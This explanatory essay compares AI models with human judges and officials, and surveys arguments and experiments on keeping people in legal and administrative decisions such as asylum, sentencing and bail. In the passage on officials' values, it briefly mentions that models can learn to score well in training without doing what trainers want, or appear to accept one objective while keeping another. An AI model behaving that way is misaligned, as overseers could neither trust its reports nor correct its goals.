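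They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's later good works in its explanations but dismissed them. When they asked for a realist approach, it produced moral and practical arguments for the same result as before.

In 12 of 14 further tests, which used newer models or different settings, the models' answers were closer to the students' than to the judges'. They could still be far from the students' answers, though. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges by about 60.

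### The car accident

Because a war crimes appeal is an unusual case for an American judge, Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary problem. A woman had been badly hurt in a friend's car. Under Nebraska law she was entitled to $750,000 for pain and other non-financial harm, but Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000. The accident had happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

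Some judges had to decide the case as a Wyoming court, which follows a plain rule and applies the law of the place of the accident. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, which follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to be the friends' home state. They also varied which of the two friends was more likeable.

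In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran this experiment 200 times with GPT-5. In every run, the model gave the answer that the designers considered legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more likeable party.

The 52% figure combines two different results. Under Wyoming's rule, where the answer key is hard to dispute, 10 of 13 judges followed the key, while 22 of 48 did under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the standard allows only one answer, since the materials also list the place of the injury and other links as relevant. If they are right, some of the 26 judges who departed from the key were using discretion the law gave them, and GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the designers' reading.

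That can't excuse all 26 decisions. In 14 of them, the judge said the friends lived in different states, which was true only because the driver had moved after the accident. The legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. This was a plain mistake, and GPT-5 did not make it. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, though, so they might do better in a real case.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90% and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the law of the friends' home state every time, which was right in all the South Dakota cases but none of the Wyoming ones. It would have scored 100% on a test with only South Dakota cases. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, and if they scored highly on one type of case, they would also need testing on the other type.

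Posner and Saran compare repeated runs of one model to asking the same person again and again, so GPT-5's 200 identical results are not equivalent to 200 judges agreeing. If every court used that model, differences between judges would disappear, but any error it made would reach every court. If courts chose different models, the differences could return, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 disagreed about every Wyoming case. An agency that audits its staff for noise should therefore also test its software by running the same files with the question reworded and with each new version of the model.

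### The average judge as a yardstick

Unlike the car accident, sentencing has no answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. It uses the judges' average in place of an answer key. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were.

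The researchers accept that the correct sentence is unknown, but argue that a model which beats the judges on this measure must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. The five burglary sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years can test that argument. On average, the judges are 2.4 years from their own mean of 6. A model that always gives 6 years has no deviation, and one that always gives 8 deviates by 2 years, so both beat the judges. The table gives the average error in years if the correct sentence were 3, 6 or 9 years.

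| Right sentence | Average judge | Model that always says 6 | Model that always says 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 years | 2.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 years | 3.4 | 3 | 1 |

The model that gives 6 does better than the average judge in every row. The mean of a set of guesses can never be further from the truth than the guesses are on average, so a model that matched the judges' mean exactly would be an improvement whatever the right sentence was. But a model can be closer to the mean than the judges are and still do worse than they do. The model that gives 8 passes the Haifa test, yet it is much worse than the average judge if the right sentence is 3.

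Even the model that outputs 6 gets its advantage from averaging, not from insight into burglary. A court could get the same benefit by having five judges sentence independently and taking the mean, though that would cost far more. The model also repeats any error the judges share. If judges as a group punished rape too lightly because of old assumptions about victims, the model would be too lenient as well, and the one judge who recognized that those assumptions were wrong would look the least accurate.

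### Is departing from the rule an error or wisdom?

The judges in the war crimes experiment can be seen as worse decision-makers than GPT-4o because they let a man's later good works influence a question about what he had done during the war. They can also be seen as better, since people want judges to notice when a rule would produce a bad result, and these judges did. Posner and Saran take the second view seriously and say that no objective standard can settle which decisions were better.

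The Kansas cap gives the second view some support. Judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the experiment's designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. The sample is too small to prove that judges were avoiding the cap, but many American judges think such caps are unjust, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. Kansas's own court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment, ruling that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. Two of the judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's plain rule said openly that they were relying on a public policy exception, a reason that an appeal court could examine and accept or reject.

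Sympathy for the war crimes defendant is harder to defend, because none of the judges mentioned it in their written explanations, so the losing side could not respond to it. Posner and Saran concede that remorse might arguably be evidence of a defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes, but no judge made that argument. When the earlier ruling went against the sympathetic defendant, 60% of the judges let him off, so even if mercy was right, whether he received it depended on which judge he got.

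Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o is the better judge mainly because it resembles the students. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a 2026 lecture, quotes Posner asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but the comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests. Students could be better than judges at applying one precedent to one set of papers, which is all the experiment tested, and still be much worse at running a trial or questioning a witness.

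Sometimes a legislature has already decided what judges should ignore. Posner and Saran discuss Kleinberg and colleagues' work on bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could cut the number of people in jail by 41.9% with no rise in crime. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may have preserved public confidence in the system by departing from the law. But the legislature had deliberately excluded those considerations, and by using them judges jailed people who would have been released under the law.

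Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise a different use of AI, in which judges ask a chatbot what the words of a law ordinarily mean. Their argument also bears on whether a model's consistency makes it objective. The meaning of a word depends on context, and someone has to choose which context counts. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), US Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex disagreed about whether it protected gay and transgender employees. They differed partly over whether attitudes to homosexuality in 1964 were relevant. Pruss and Allen argue that no survey or model could settle that, because it is a question about how to read the law.

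Pruss and Allen accept that judges would probably become more consistent if they all gave the same model the same prompt. But they think this would only move the subjective choices to the people who built the model and wrote the prompt, where those choices are harder to see. They make a similar criticism of a test by two legal scholars, Engel and McAdams, who tried different prompts on a model until its answers about what counts as a "vehicle" resembled those in a survey of the public. Pruss and Allen see this as choosing the right answer in advance and then getting the model to reproduce it.

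A good reply to part of this is that consistency is part of what justice requires, as well as a sign of accuracy. Posner and Saran give consistency as one reason for following precedent, because it makes the courts more legitimate and treats people fairly. If two burglars with the same record commit the same crime and one gets 2 years while the other gets 10, the second has a complaint even if nobody can say what the right sentence was. Moving the choice to one place would at least give them the same sentence. Critics could then argue about one policy instead of guessing at the habits of hundreds of judges, but only if they could find out what the policy was, so Pruss and Allen's worry about hidden choices remains.

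Treating like cases alike also requires deciding which cases are alike. A system that gave every two-month discrepancy the same weight would treat Miriam the same as someone who invented a raid and forgot the details. One of her caseworkers would consider these the same kind of case until she proves otherwise, while the other would say her explanation about the calendar makes hers different.

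## What are the arguments for leaving these decisions to people?

When a decision has a ground truth, we can measure how much accuracy is lost by preferring people to machines. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. Nobody could make that comparison in Miriam's case, because nothing like digging up a pipe could show whether the decision was right. The arguments for leaving decisions like hers to people therefore rest mostly on something other than accuracy.

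Flint is one of the examples in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), which asks whether people should have a right to have a person decide their case. European data protection law already grants a version of this right. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. He finds that none of them supports a general right, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, from a system that has sound training data and respects due process, privacy and equality. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European right has failed, and argues that the law should protect human agency by other means. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay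 on Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, concludes from it that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. That standard works for Flint's water pipes, but in a contested decision people disagree about what "better" means.

Huq's argument covers high-volume decisions with enough past data to support good predictions, such as bail and welfare. It excludes decisions that call for ethical judgement. Huq says machines should not make these, because a developer has to specify fully what a learning system should aim at, and nobody can do that for morals. This technical reason is weaker than it was in 2020, because language models can now apply a loose legal standard that nobody has turned into a numerical target. If people should decide only because machines can't, the case for people will disappear as machines improve. Most of the six main arguments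 for human decision-making would still hold even if a machine were good at the job.

### Authority

One argument is that a person must make the decision because an AI cannot be held accountable for it. Only someone with legal authority may refuse Miriam protection, and they must answer for that decision by explaining it to a court or to Parliament and facing consequences if the explanation fails. An AI cannot hold or lose an office, and no committee can punish it.

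The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Britain's Home Secretary answers to Parliament for thousands of asylum decisions a year and reads almost none of the files. A minister could answer for an AI's decisions in the same way. Those decisions might also be easier to correct. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on AI in American government, points out that when one of thousands of human adjudicators is biased, a successful appeal corrects one decision and may not change how that person decides the next case. A court-ordered correction to an agency's algorithm applies to every later case.

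Ministers can properly answer only for choices they understand and can change. A minister can cite an error rate for software that calculates tax, but there is none for software that decides what counts as persecution. The minister then has to defend the standard itself, for instance by explaining why three weeks in a cell counts and an hour of shouting does not. A minister can take the blame for a standard that nobody in the ministry chose, but cannot justify it.

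Caputo calls one way of hiding such choices "values laundering". An AI system settles a question on which reasonable people disagree, and its output looks like a technical finding, so nobody debates the values behind it. Suppose a contractor sets an asylum tool to recommend refusal when a claimant's credibility score is below 60 instead of below 40. The change affects how many truthful claimants Britain turns away in order to catch liars, but the documentation lists it only as a threshold. Officials may find this convenient because they can blame the system for harm caused by a policy choice. Caputo would make agencies state on the record how they chose such settings. He also notes that values laundering does not require AI, since science advisers can make a political choice look like a scientific one.

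Caputo distinguishes three types of administrative work. AI could do much of the high-volume casework that applies fairly definite criteria, such as benefit claims. In technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality limits, it could help experts and their overseers with the evidence. In value-laden tradeoffs, it should only set out the options and who would gain or lose from each. Asylum has features of both the first and third types. Officials apply a written test to large numbers of claims, but in individual cases they again face the value-laden question of what counts as persecution.

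### Reasons

One argument is that the state owes a justification to anyone it harms. Someone has to offer that justification as a good reason for the decision, defend it when challenged, and change the decision if the defence fails, which goes beyond explaining what caused the result. A language model can write the text of a justification, but it can't take on those commitments. On this view, a person has to make the decision, or at least adopt the reasons as their own.

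Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons. The US Supreme Court usually declines to hear cases without saying why, and trial judges rule on objections in a word. When officials do give reasons, these may not be the real ones, as with the judges who favoured a sympathetic war crimes defendant but never mentioned sympathy. Posner raised the same doubt about AI in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, saying that a model's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its decisions. Caputo thinks AI may eventually have the advantage here, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings in ways they cannot inspect an official's brain, although current techniques reveal only a little.

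AI could also give many people better reasons for decisions than they get now. Caputo describes the typical benefit refusal as a form letter that cites obscure criteria. A model could cheaply tell each claimant which medical evidence fell short and what an appeal would need to show.

Even so, written reasons are useful whatever caused the decision. If the reason given for refusing Miriam is that she never explained the two dates, her lawyer can point to the page of the transcript where she did, and the tribunal can overturn the refusal. This works whether a caseworker or a model drafted the reasons, as long as someone with authority has accepted them and must defend or withdraw them.

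A signature alone does not show that anyone has accepted the reasons for a decision. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would sign the rulings they agreed with and revise the others, and the department would investigate each discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes is hardly long enough to read a transcript, and since only disagreement would lead to an investigation, referees would have a reason to agree. A claimant could then receive a ruling signed by a referee even though nobody had weighed the reasons for it.

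Some people think facing a human decision-maker is also a matter of dignity. Huq doubts it, because an official may be rushed, dislike the claimant, or make her describe her worst experiences to a powerful stranger. Miriam might find it easier to talk about her detention to a machine. But this argument only concerns interviews, and a claimant who prefers to give her account to a machine may still want a person to answer for the refusal.

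### Hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, argues that some choices have no best option. *Human in the Loop!* (Chang, 2024) defines a hard choice as one between options that people can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, gives the example of choosing between commercial law and philosophy as a career. If the two careers were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. For many people, the extra salary would not settle the choice, which suggests that the careers were not equal.

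Public choices can have the same structure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, there may not always be an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most.

The argument for people is that when two options are on a par, comparing them more carefully will not reveal a winner, so a machine has no answer to discover. Chang allows a coin flip when the chooser lacks information, when the options cannot be compared at all, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open, but not when the options are on a par. The chooser can instead commit to one option, which creates a reason to choose it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of a woman choosing a partner. By committing to Harry, she makes him the best person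 for her to spend her life with. If she only drifts into the relationship, Harry remains on a par with Tom and Dick. Chang considers this ability to create reasons by committing central to human agency, and thinks machines lack it.

Many AI systems could not recognise such a choice. A system that gives every option a total score cannot represent parity, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which pursue several objectives by optimisation cannot identify incommensurable options, meaning options that no common scale can rank. Such an agent may present its choice as the best when no option was best.

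Chang proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices and involve people in them, rather than leaving every decision to people. Chang expects machines that decide for us to spread and regrets calls to ban them.

Commitment makes sense in the example of Harry because the woman who commits will live with the result. A caseworker who committed to a generous view of persecution would be doing so on Miriam's behalf. A colleague might commit to a strict view, so Miriam's safety would depend on who got her file. One could reply that a public can commit through its institutions. A parliament could decide to put the worst-off patients first, apply that policy to everybody, and reconsider it later. This keeps Chang's point that somebody has to take a stand, but the stand becomes a general policy that the official handling the file has to follow.

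In the Chicago lecture, Posner also wanted a person to make close calls, preferring "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". But people can also argue about an AI's choice if the agency publishes it, so his argument supports openness more than human judgement.

The argument from hard choices also covers fewer cases than it may appear to. It applies only to parity, whereas doubt about whether the police held Miriam, for example, is uncertainty about a fact. Some philosophers also think apparent cases of parity arise only because "better" is a vague word. If they are right, Chang's account would allow an arbitrary choice in those cases, which a machine could make as well as a person.

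### Individual justice

Rules and models generalise, and any generalisation can miss something that matters in a particular case. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) discusses individual justice, a demanding ideal that requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A trained model can only generalise from earlier cases, so if the state owes people individual justice, a person has to decide. Binns accepts that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

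Others have made similar arguments about criminal courts. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms use facts about populations, whereas the law has traditionally evaluated each individual carefully. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that predictive tools would infringe a right to be treated as an individual even if they were accurate and fair between groups. Sabera starts from negative retributivism, the view that the state must not punish people more than they deserve, and a forecast of what someone will do is not evidence of what they deserve for what they have done.

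However, people generalise too. A caseworker who distrusts a claimant for muddling dates is probably relying on experience with earlier claimants. Huq adds that a developer can give a machine detailed evidence about one person, and that a human official can rely on statistics.

Huq sees some merit in the complaint about statistics, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from these odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's evidence would have changed but the owner's would not. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state assigns blame for past acts, because people have less reason to behave well if their behaviour does not affect the evidence against them. But deterrence is the state's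 interest and not the individual's, and most government algorithms make predictions instead of assigning blame, so Huq does not think the difference can support a general right to a human decision.

It may matter more in asylum than Huq's discussion suggests. If an official refused Miriam because most claimants with conflicting dates had lied, the evidence against her would have been the same even if she was telling the truth. She could fairly complain about that, although nobody is trying to deter her from anything. But her complaint would be about the kind of evidence used. It would apply to a caseworker who relied on twenty years' experience of muddled dates, but not to an AI that examined her own case by working out whether her calendar could produce that particular mistake.

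Letting officials make exceptions also conflicts with equal treatment, which is one of the best reasons for using machines. An official who makes an exception for Miriam may not make one for the next claimant, who gives the same explanation but is less likeable. Binns recognises this tension and raises another problem, which arises when people review only some of a system's decisions. If the software sends unusual files to a caseworker and decides the rest itself, claimants whose files look ordinary never get individual attention, even if their circumstances are unusual in a way the software missed.

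An agency can reduce the conflict by recording its exceptions. If Miriam's explanation about the calendar is good enough, the official can write down why, and officials can then accept the same explanation from everyone who gives it. This gives up part of Binns's ideal, because officials would be comparing later claimants with Miriam. But it keeps the individual attention that revealed the difference, and it answers the objection that only likeable people benefit.

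### Information

A human decision-maker can find out things that are missing from a person's file. Huq gives an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost her federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only when a conscientious official looked into the result. The argument is that files are often wrong or incomplete, the people they describe can often supply what is missing, and a person is better placed than a model to ask for it and understand the answer.

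Unlike most of the other arguments, this one is about accuracy, so better machines could weaken it. A language model can already ask follow-up questions in an interview. Huq objects that human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone asks for a human review. The reviewers reverse 60 of the 100 wrong refusals. But they also reverse 90 of the 900 correct refusals, because some people with weak claims tell persuasive stories. That leaves 40 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful awards, or 130 errors instead of the original 100.

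Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq also cites federal sentencing in the United States, where differences between judges grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places, after the guidelines became advisory. The sentencing example is weaker evidence of error, since some of the new variation may have reflected real differences between offenders. Huq doubts that it did, and notes that some studies also found wider racial disparities.

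Huq also argues that new facts are useful only if the law allows decision-makers to consider them. If a rule lists everything that matters, a claimant's further explanation doesn't affect the decision. And if the data regularly omit something important, the agency should add it for everyone, because correcting cases one at a time may delay the broader fix.

Adding up errors treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful award as equally bad. In the benefits example, human review prevents 60 wrongful refusals but causes 90 wrongful awards, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful award. Many people would say this is true of asylum, where a wrongful refusal can send someone back to prison or torture. For contested decisions, nobody can count the errors in this way. An open standard such as persecution also lets decision-makers consider unexpected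 facts, although Huq warns that officials who apply a standard thousands of times tend to turn it into informal rules. Before the data can be repaired, someone has to notice what is missing, and Huq accepts that looking at individual cases may help with that.

### Upkeep of the standard

The meaning of a standard such as persecution depends partly on how people have applied it, and they revise it when they argue about new cases. A model trained on past decisions learns the standard as it was. If the model took over these decisions, the standard could stop developing, and officials could lose the skill to notice when it needs to change. Rebecca Crootof calls this kind of danger technological–legal lock-in (*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, 2019).

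Until 2010, British officials could refuse asylum to a gay claimant who would avoid persecution by hiding their sexuality in their home country, if living that way would be reasonably tolerable to them. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *HJ (Iran)*, an appeal by two gay men whom the Home Office had refused. A model trained on earlier refusals would have learned the old test and kept applying it.

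But after the court ruled, an agency could have changed such a model's instructions for every case at once, more quickly than it could have retrained thousands of caseworkers. Human practice can also fail to change, and the old test had lasted through many human decisions. Huq agrees that leaving a standard open can be useful, because officials can adapt it and lawmakers do not control every application. But a political system can allow for revision elsewhere, such as in its courts or legislature, without giving each person a right to a human decision.

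That answers the worry that the standard will stop changing only if somebody still finds out when it is wrong. *HJ (Iran)* reached the Supreme Court because two men and their lawyers disputed the officials' decisions, and judges were willing to reconsider the test. Appeals to human judges could still lead to such changes if an AI made the first decisions. They would work less well if claimants rarely appealed, or if the judges saw only cases that the AI had marked as difficult.

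The worry that officials will lose skill if AI makes the decisions is harder to assess. Asylum officials get so little feedback that practice may never have taught them to recognise lies, so they may have less accuracy to lose than surgeons. But they could still lose their familiarity with claimants and files, which would make it harder for them to see where a standard works badly. An agency could guard against this by having staff decide a random share of cases from start to finish.

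### Officials with values of their own

Human decision-makers may also fail to use their power as the public intended. Caputo lists some goals officials have besides their agency's mission: promotion, ideological causes, saving effort, and helping people they know. Pay, discipline and supervision align their conduct with the mission only imperfectly. Courts and managers cannot see officials' real aims, so the law requires officials to keep records and follow procedures.

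Caputo suggests that AI could reduce the need for some oversight procedures, because training acts on a model's objectives more directly than a salary does on an official's. If researchers could show that a model reliably pursued the aims of a statute, its overseers would not have to keep checking its objectives and could concentrate on its performance. Caputo calls this speculative. Models can learn to score well in training without doing what their trainers want, or appear to accept one objective while keeping another. Procedures also let people take part in decisions and make the results more legitimate, and Caputo thinks they may matter even more for these purposes as AI does more of government's work.

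Aligning a model also requires first choosing the standard it should follow. If a statute leaves the meaning of "persecution" open, someone has to choose a meaning, and a perfectly aligned model would then apply it to every claimant. Better alignment would therefore reduce the need to check individual cases for departures from the standard, but it would make the choice of standard more important.

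A human overseer raises a similar problem. Suppose Parliament has approved a detailed definition of persecution, and an AI that follows it recommends protecting Miriam. The caseworker overrides the AI because she thinks raids on unregistered churches are ordinary law enforcement. In this case, human oversight has replaced a value chosen by Parliament with the caseworker's own opinion, which nobody voted for.

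The caseworker is subject to some checks, since she must give reasons, a tribunal can reverse her decision, and her managers can discipline her. If a contractor had chosen the AI's definition, nobody would have voted for that either. The objection is therefore strongest where elected representatives have set the standard, and weaker where the law deliberately leaves officials discretion. An agency could meet much of it by allowing overrides only for reasons the law recognises and requiring officials to record them. A caseworker who thought the standard was wrong could then report this to whoever can change it, instead of applying her own standard to Miriam.

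None of this shows that machines should take over. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines would decide better because people are flawed, since it neglects the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Where the standard is unsettled, replacing the caseworker with a model would still subject Miriam to somebody's values, though not the caseworker's.

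### What each argument asks people to do

A person could decide every case, hear appeals against an AI's decisions, or set the standard the AI applies. Few of the arguments support all three roles.

| Argument | Deciding each case | Hearing appeals | Setting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Weak support: a minister can answer for decisions that others make | Some support: claimants need someone with the power to reverse a result | Strong support: someone has to defend where the line falls |
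| Reasons | Some support, if the official has time to weigh them | Strong support: an appeal makes someone defend the reasons or withdraw them | Some support: the standard needs a justification too |
| Hard choices | Weak support: results would depend on each official's commitments | Weak support, for the same cause | Strong support: a public body can commit on everyone's behalf |
| Individual justice | Strong support, at a cost in consistency | Strong support for those who appeal | Little support: a standard is general by nature |
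| Information | Some support, if the official talks to the claimant | Strong support: claimants can say what is missing from the file | Little support, except where many files lack the same thing |
| Upkeep | Some support: a share of the cases may be enough | Strong support: disputes show where a standard is out of date | Strong support: someone has to make the revision |

More of these arguments strongly support appeals than strongly support either of the other roles, but appeals help only the people who bring them. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to affect who appeals. If an agency relied on appeals alone, people might review mainly the cases of claimants with good lawyers, and Miriam may not have a good lawyer.

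The arguments for having a person decide every case depend on what that person does. Most of them hold for a caseworker who interviews Miriam, asks about the calendar and writes reasons she is ready to defend. If the caseworker had only five minutes to approve a recommendation, she would be unlikely to discover anything missing from the file or give Miriam individual justice, and she would have no say in what counts as persecution.

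## Does human review of AI recommendations change decisions for the better?

When governments use algorithms for serious decisions, an official usually receives the algorithm's advice and can reject it. Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that officials can tell when to reject a recommendation. Green concludes that the vast majority of research contradicts this assumption. People tend to override good advice and follow bad advice. Training only partly helps, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

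Researchers had to know which advice was bad to study this, so they mostly used tasks with a recorded outcome. Their results are good evidence about whether people notice a machine's factual and predictive errors, but weaker evidence about decisions like Miriam's.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

In experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to make predictions with the help of a risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate, but they could not judge when to trust it, and when they departed from it they usually made the predictions worse. They also showed racial bias in using it. Professionals make similar mistakes. Green cites research in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

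A later experiment by Green and Chen (2021) is more relevant to contested decisions because it examined what people did with their predictions. In it, 2,140 lay people acted as bail judges or as officials who approve government loans. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task they became more cautious, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the bail task the change widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. Advice about a factual question, such as how likely someone is to repay, had altered a value judgement about how much risk to accept. According to Green, people do not realise this is happening.

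The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a computer fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child-protection hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will go into care or be the subject of another call. The workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk of care is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the software misread some families' records, often returning a zero for families that had a history, so some workers saw the wrong score.

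De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores for 11,802 of these referrals with recalculated scores. Workers investigated 66% of the families with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those whose recalculated score did not justify the flag. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families who should have had a higher score and 15% of the others.

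De-Arteaga and colleagues think this worked partly because the workers had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, so new staff might not do as well.

In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the recalculated one, and nobody knows which of the children were in danger. The workers and the software relied on many of the same records, so if both treated a history of benefit claims as a sign of danger, their agreement would count as a success. Some scores also differed because the records had changed during the case, possibly because of the investigation itself, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault. The study is still good evidence that experienced people can catch factual errors if they can see the evidence themselves. But a zero in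 place of a family's history is a clear error, and it is much easier to notice than a doubtful idea of neglect built into a score.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies covering a wider range of tasks, in which a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better on its own and increased it when the person was. If that pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves. But these results provide little evidence about decisions that have no correct answer to score against.

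### Following advice unevenly

Officials who review AI recommendations may rely too much on the automated system, a tendency called automation bias. They may also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it when it does not, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

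A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials were more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. If so, awareness can reduce the problem, but the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether overseers prevent discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or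 lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed it as much as the second group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led professionals to favour men and made things worse for Italians.

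Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, or distrust of an algorithm even when it is more accurate, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that checks by individuals are not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

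The experiment also shows how hard it is to define good reviewing. A banker who always followed the generic AI could expect to earn more than by deciding alone, but would also have favoured men. Whether that counts as relying too much on the AI depends on whether the banker's job is to maximise repayment or to treat applicants equally. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

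### A language model in the courts

These studies used scores, grades and short predictions, but officials can now get help from a language model with almost any part of a case. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. One group of 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. The judges trained to use JudgeGPT sent it about 212 prompts each, while those who got it with the general course sent about 25.

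In a district where about a fifth of judges were trained, which was typical, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This estimate is less certain than the figures for individual judges because it compares districts before and after the training and uses only one year of data from after the training.

These cases have no correct answers to check against, so Mehmood and colleagues used other signs of quality. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1%. But a losing party may accept a bad ruling because an appeal costs too much, and it will take years to find out how many rulings higher courts reverse. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without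 the chatbot. The model may have been biased toward AI-assisted writing, which was more common in the first group's later opinions. But the combined view of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choice 70.6% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%), though a clear and well-organised opinion can still reach the wrong result.

JudgeGPT was a research and drafting assistant that judges used mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their text. The trial is encouraging for that kind of help, but it did not test whether judges would notice a flaw in a recommended verdict.

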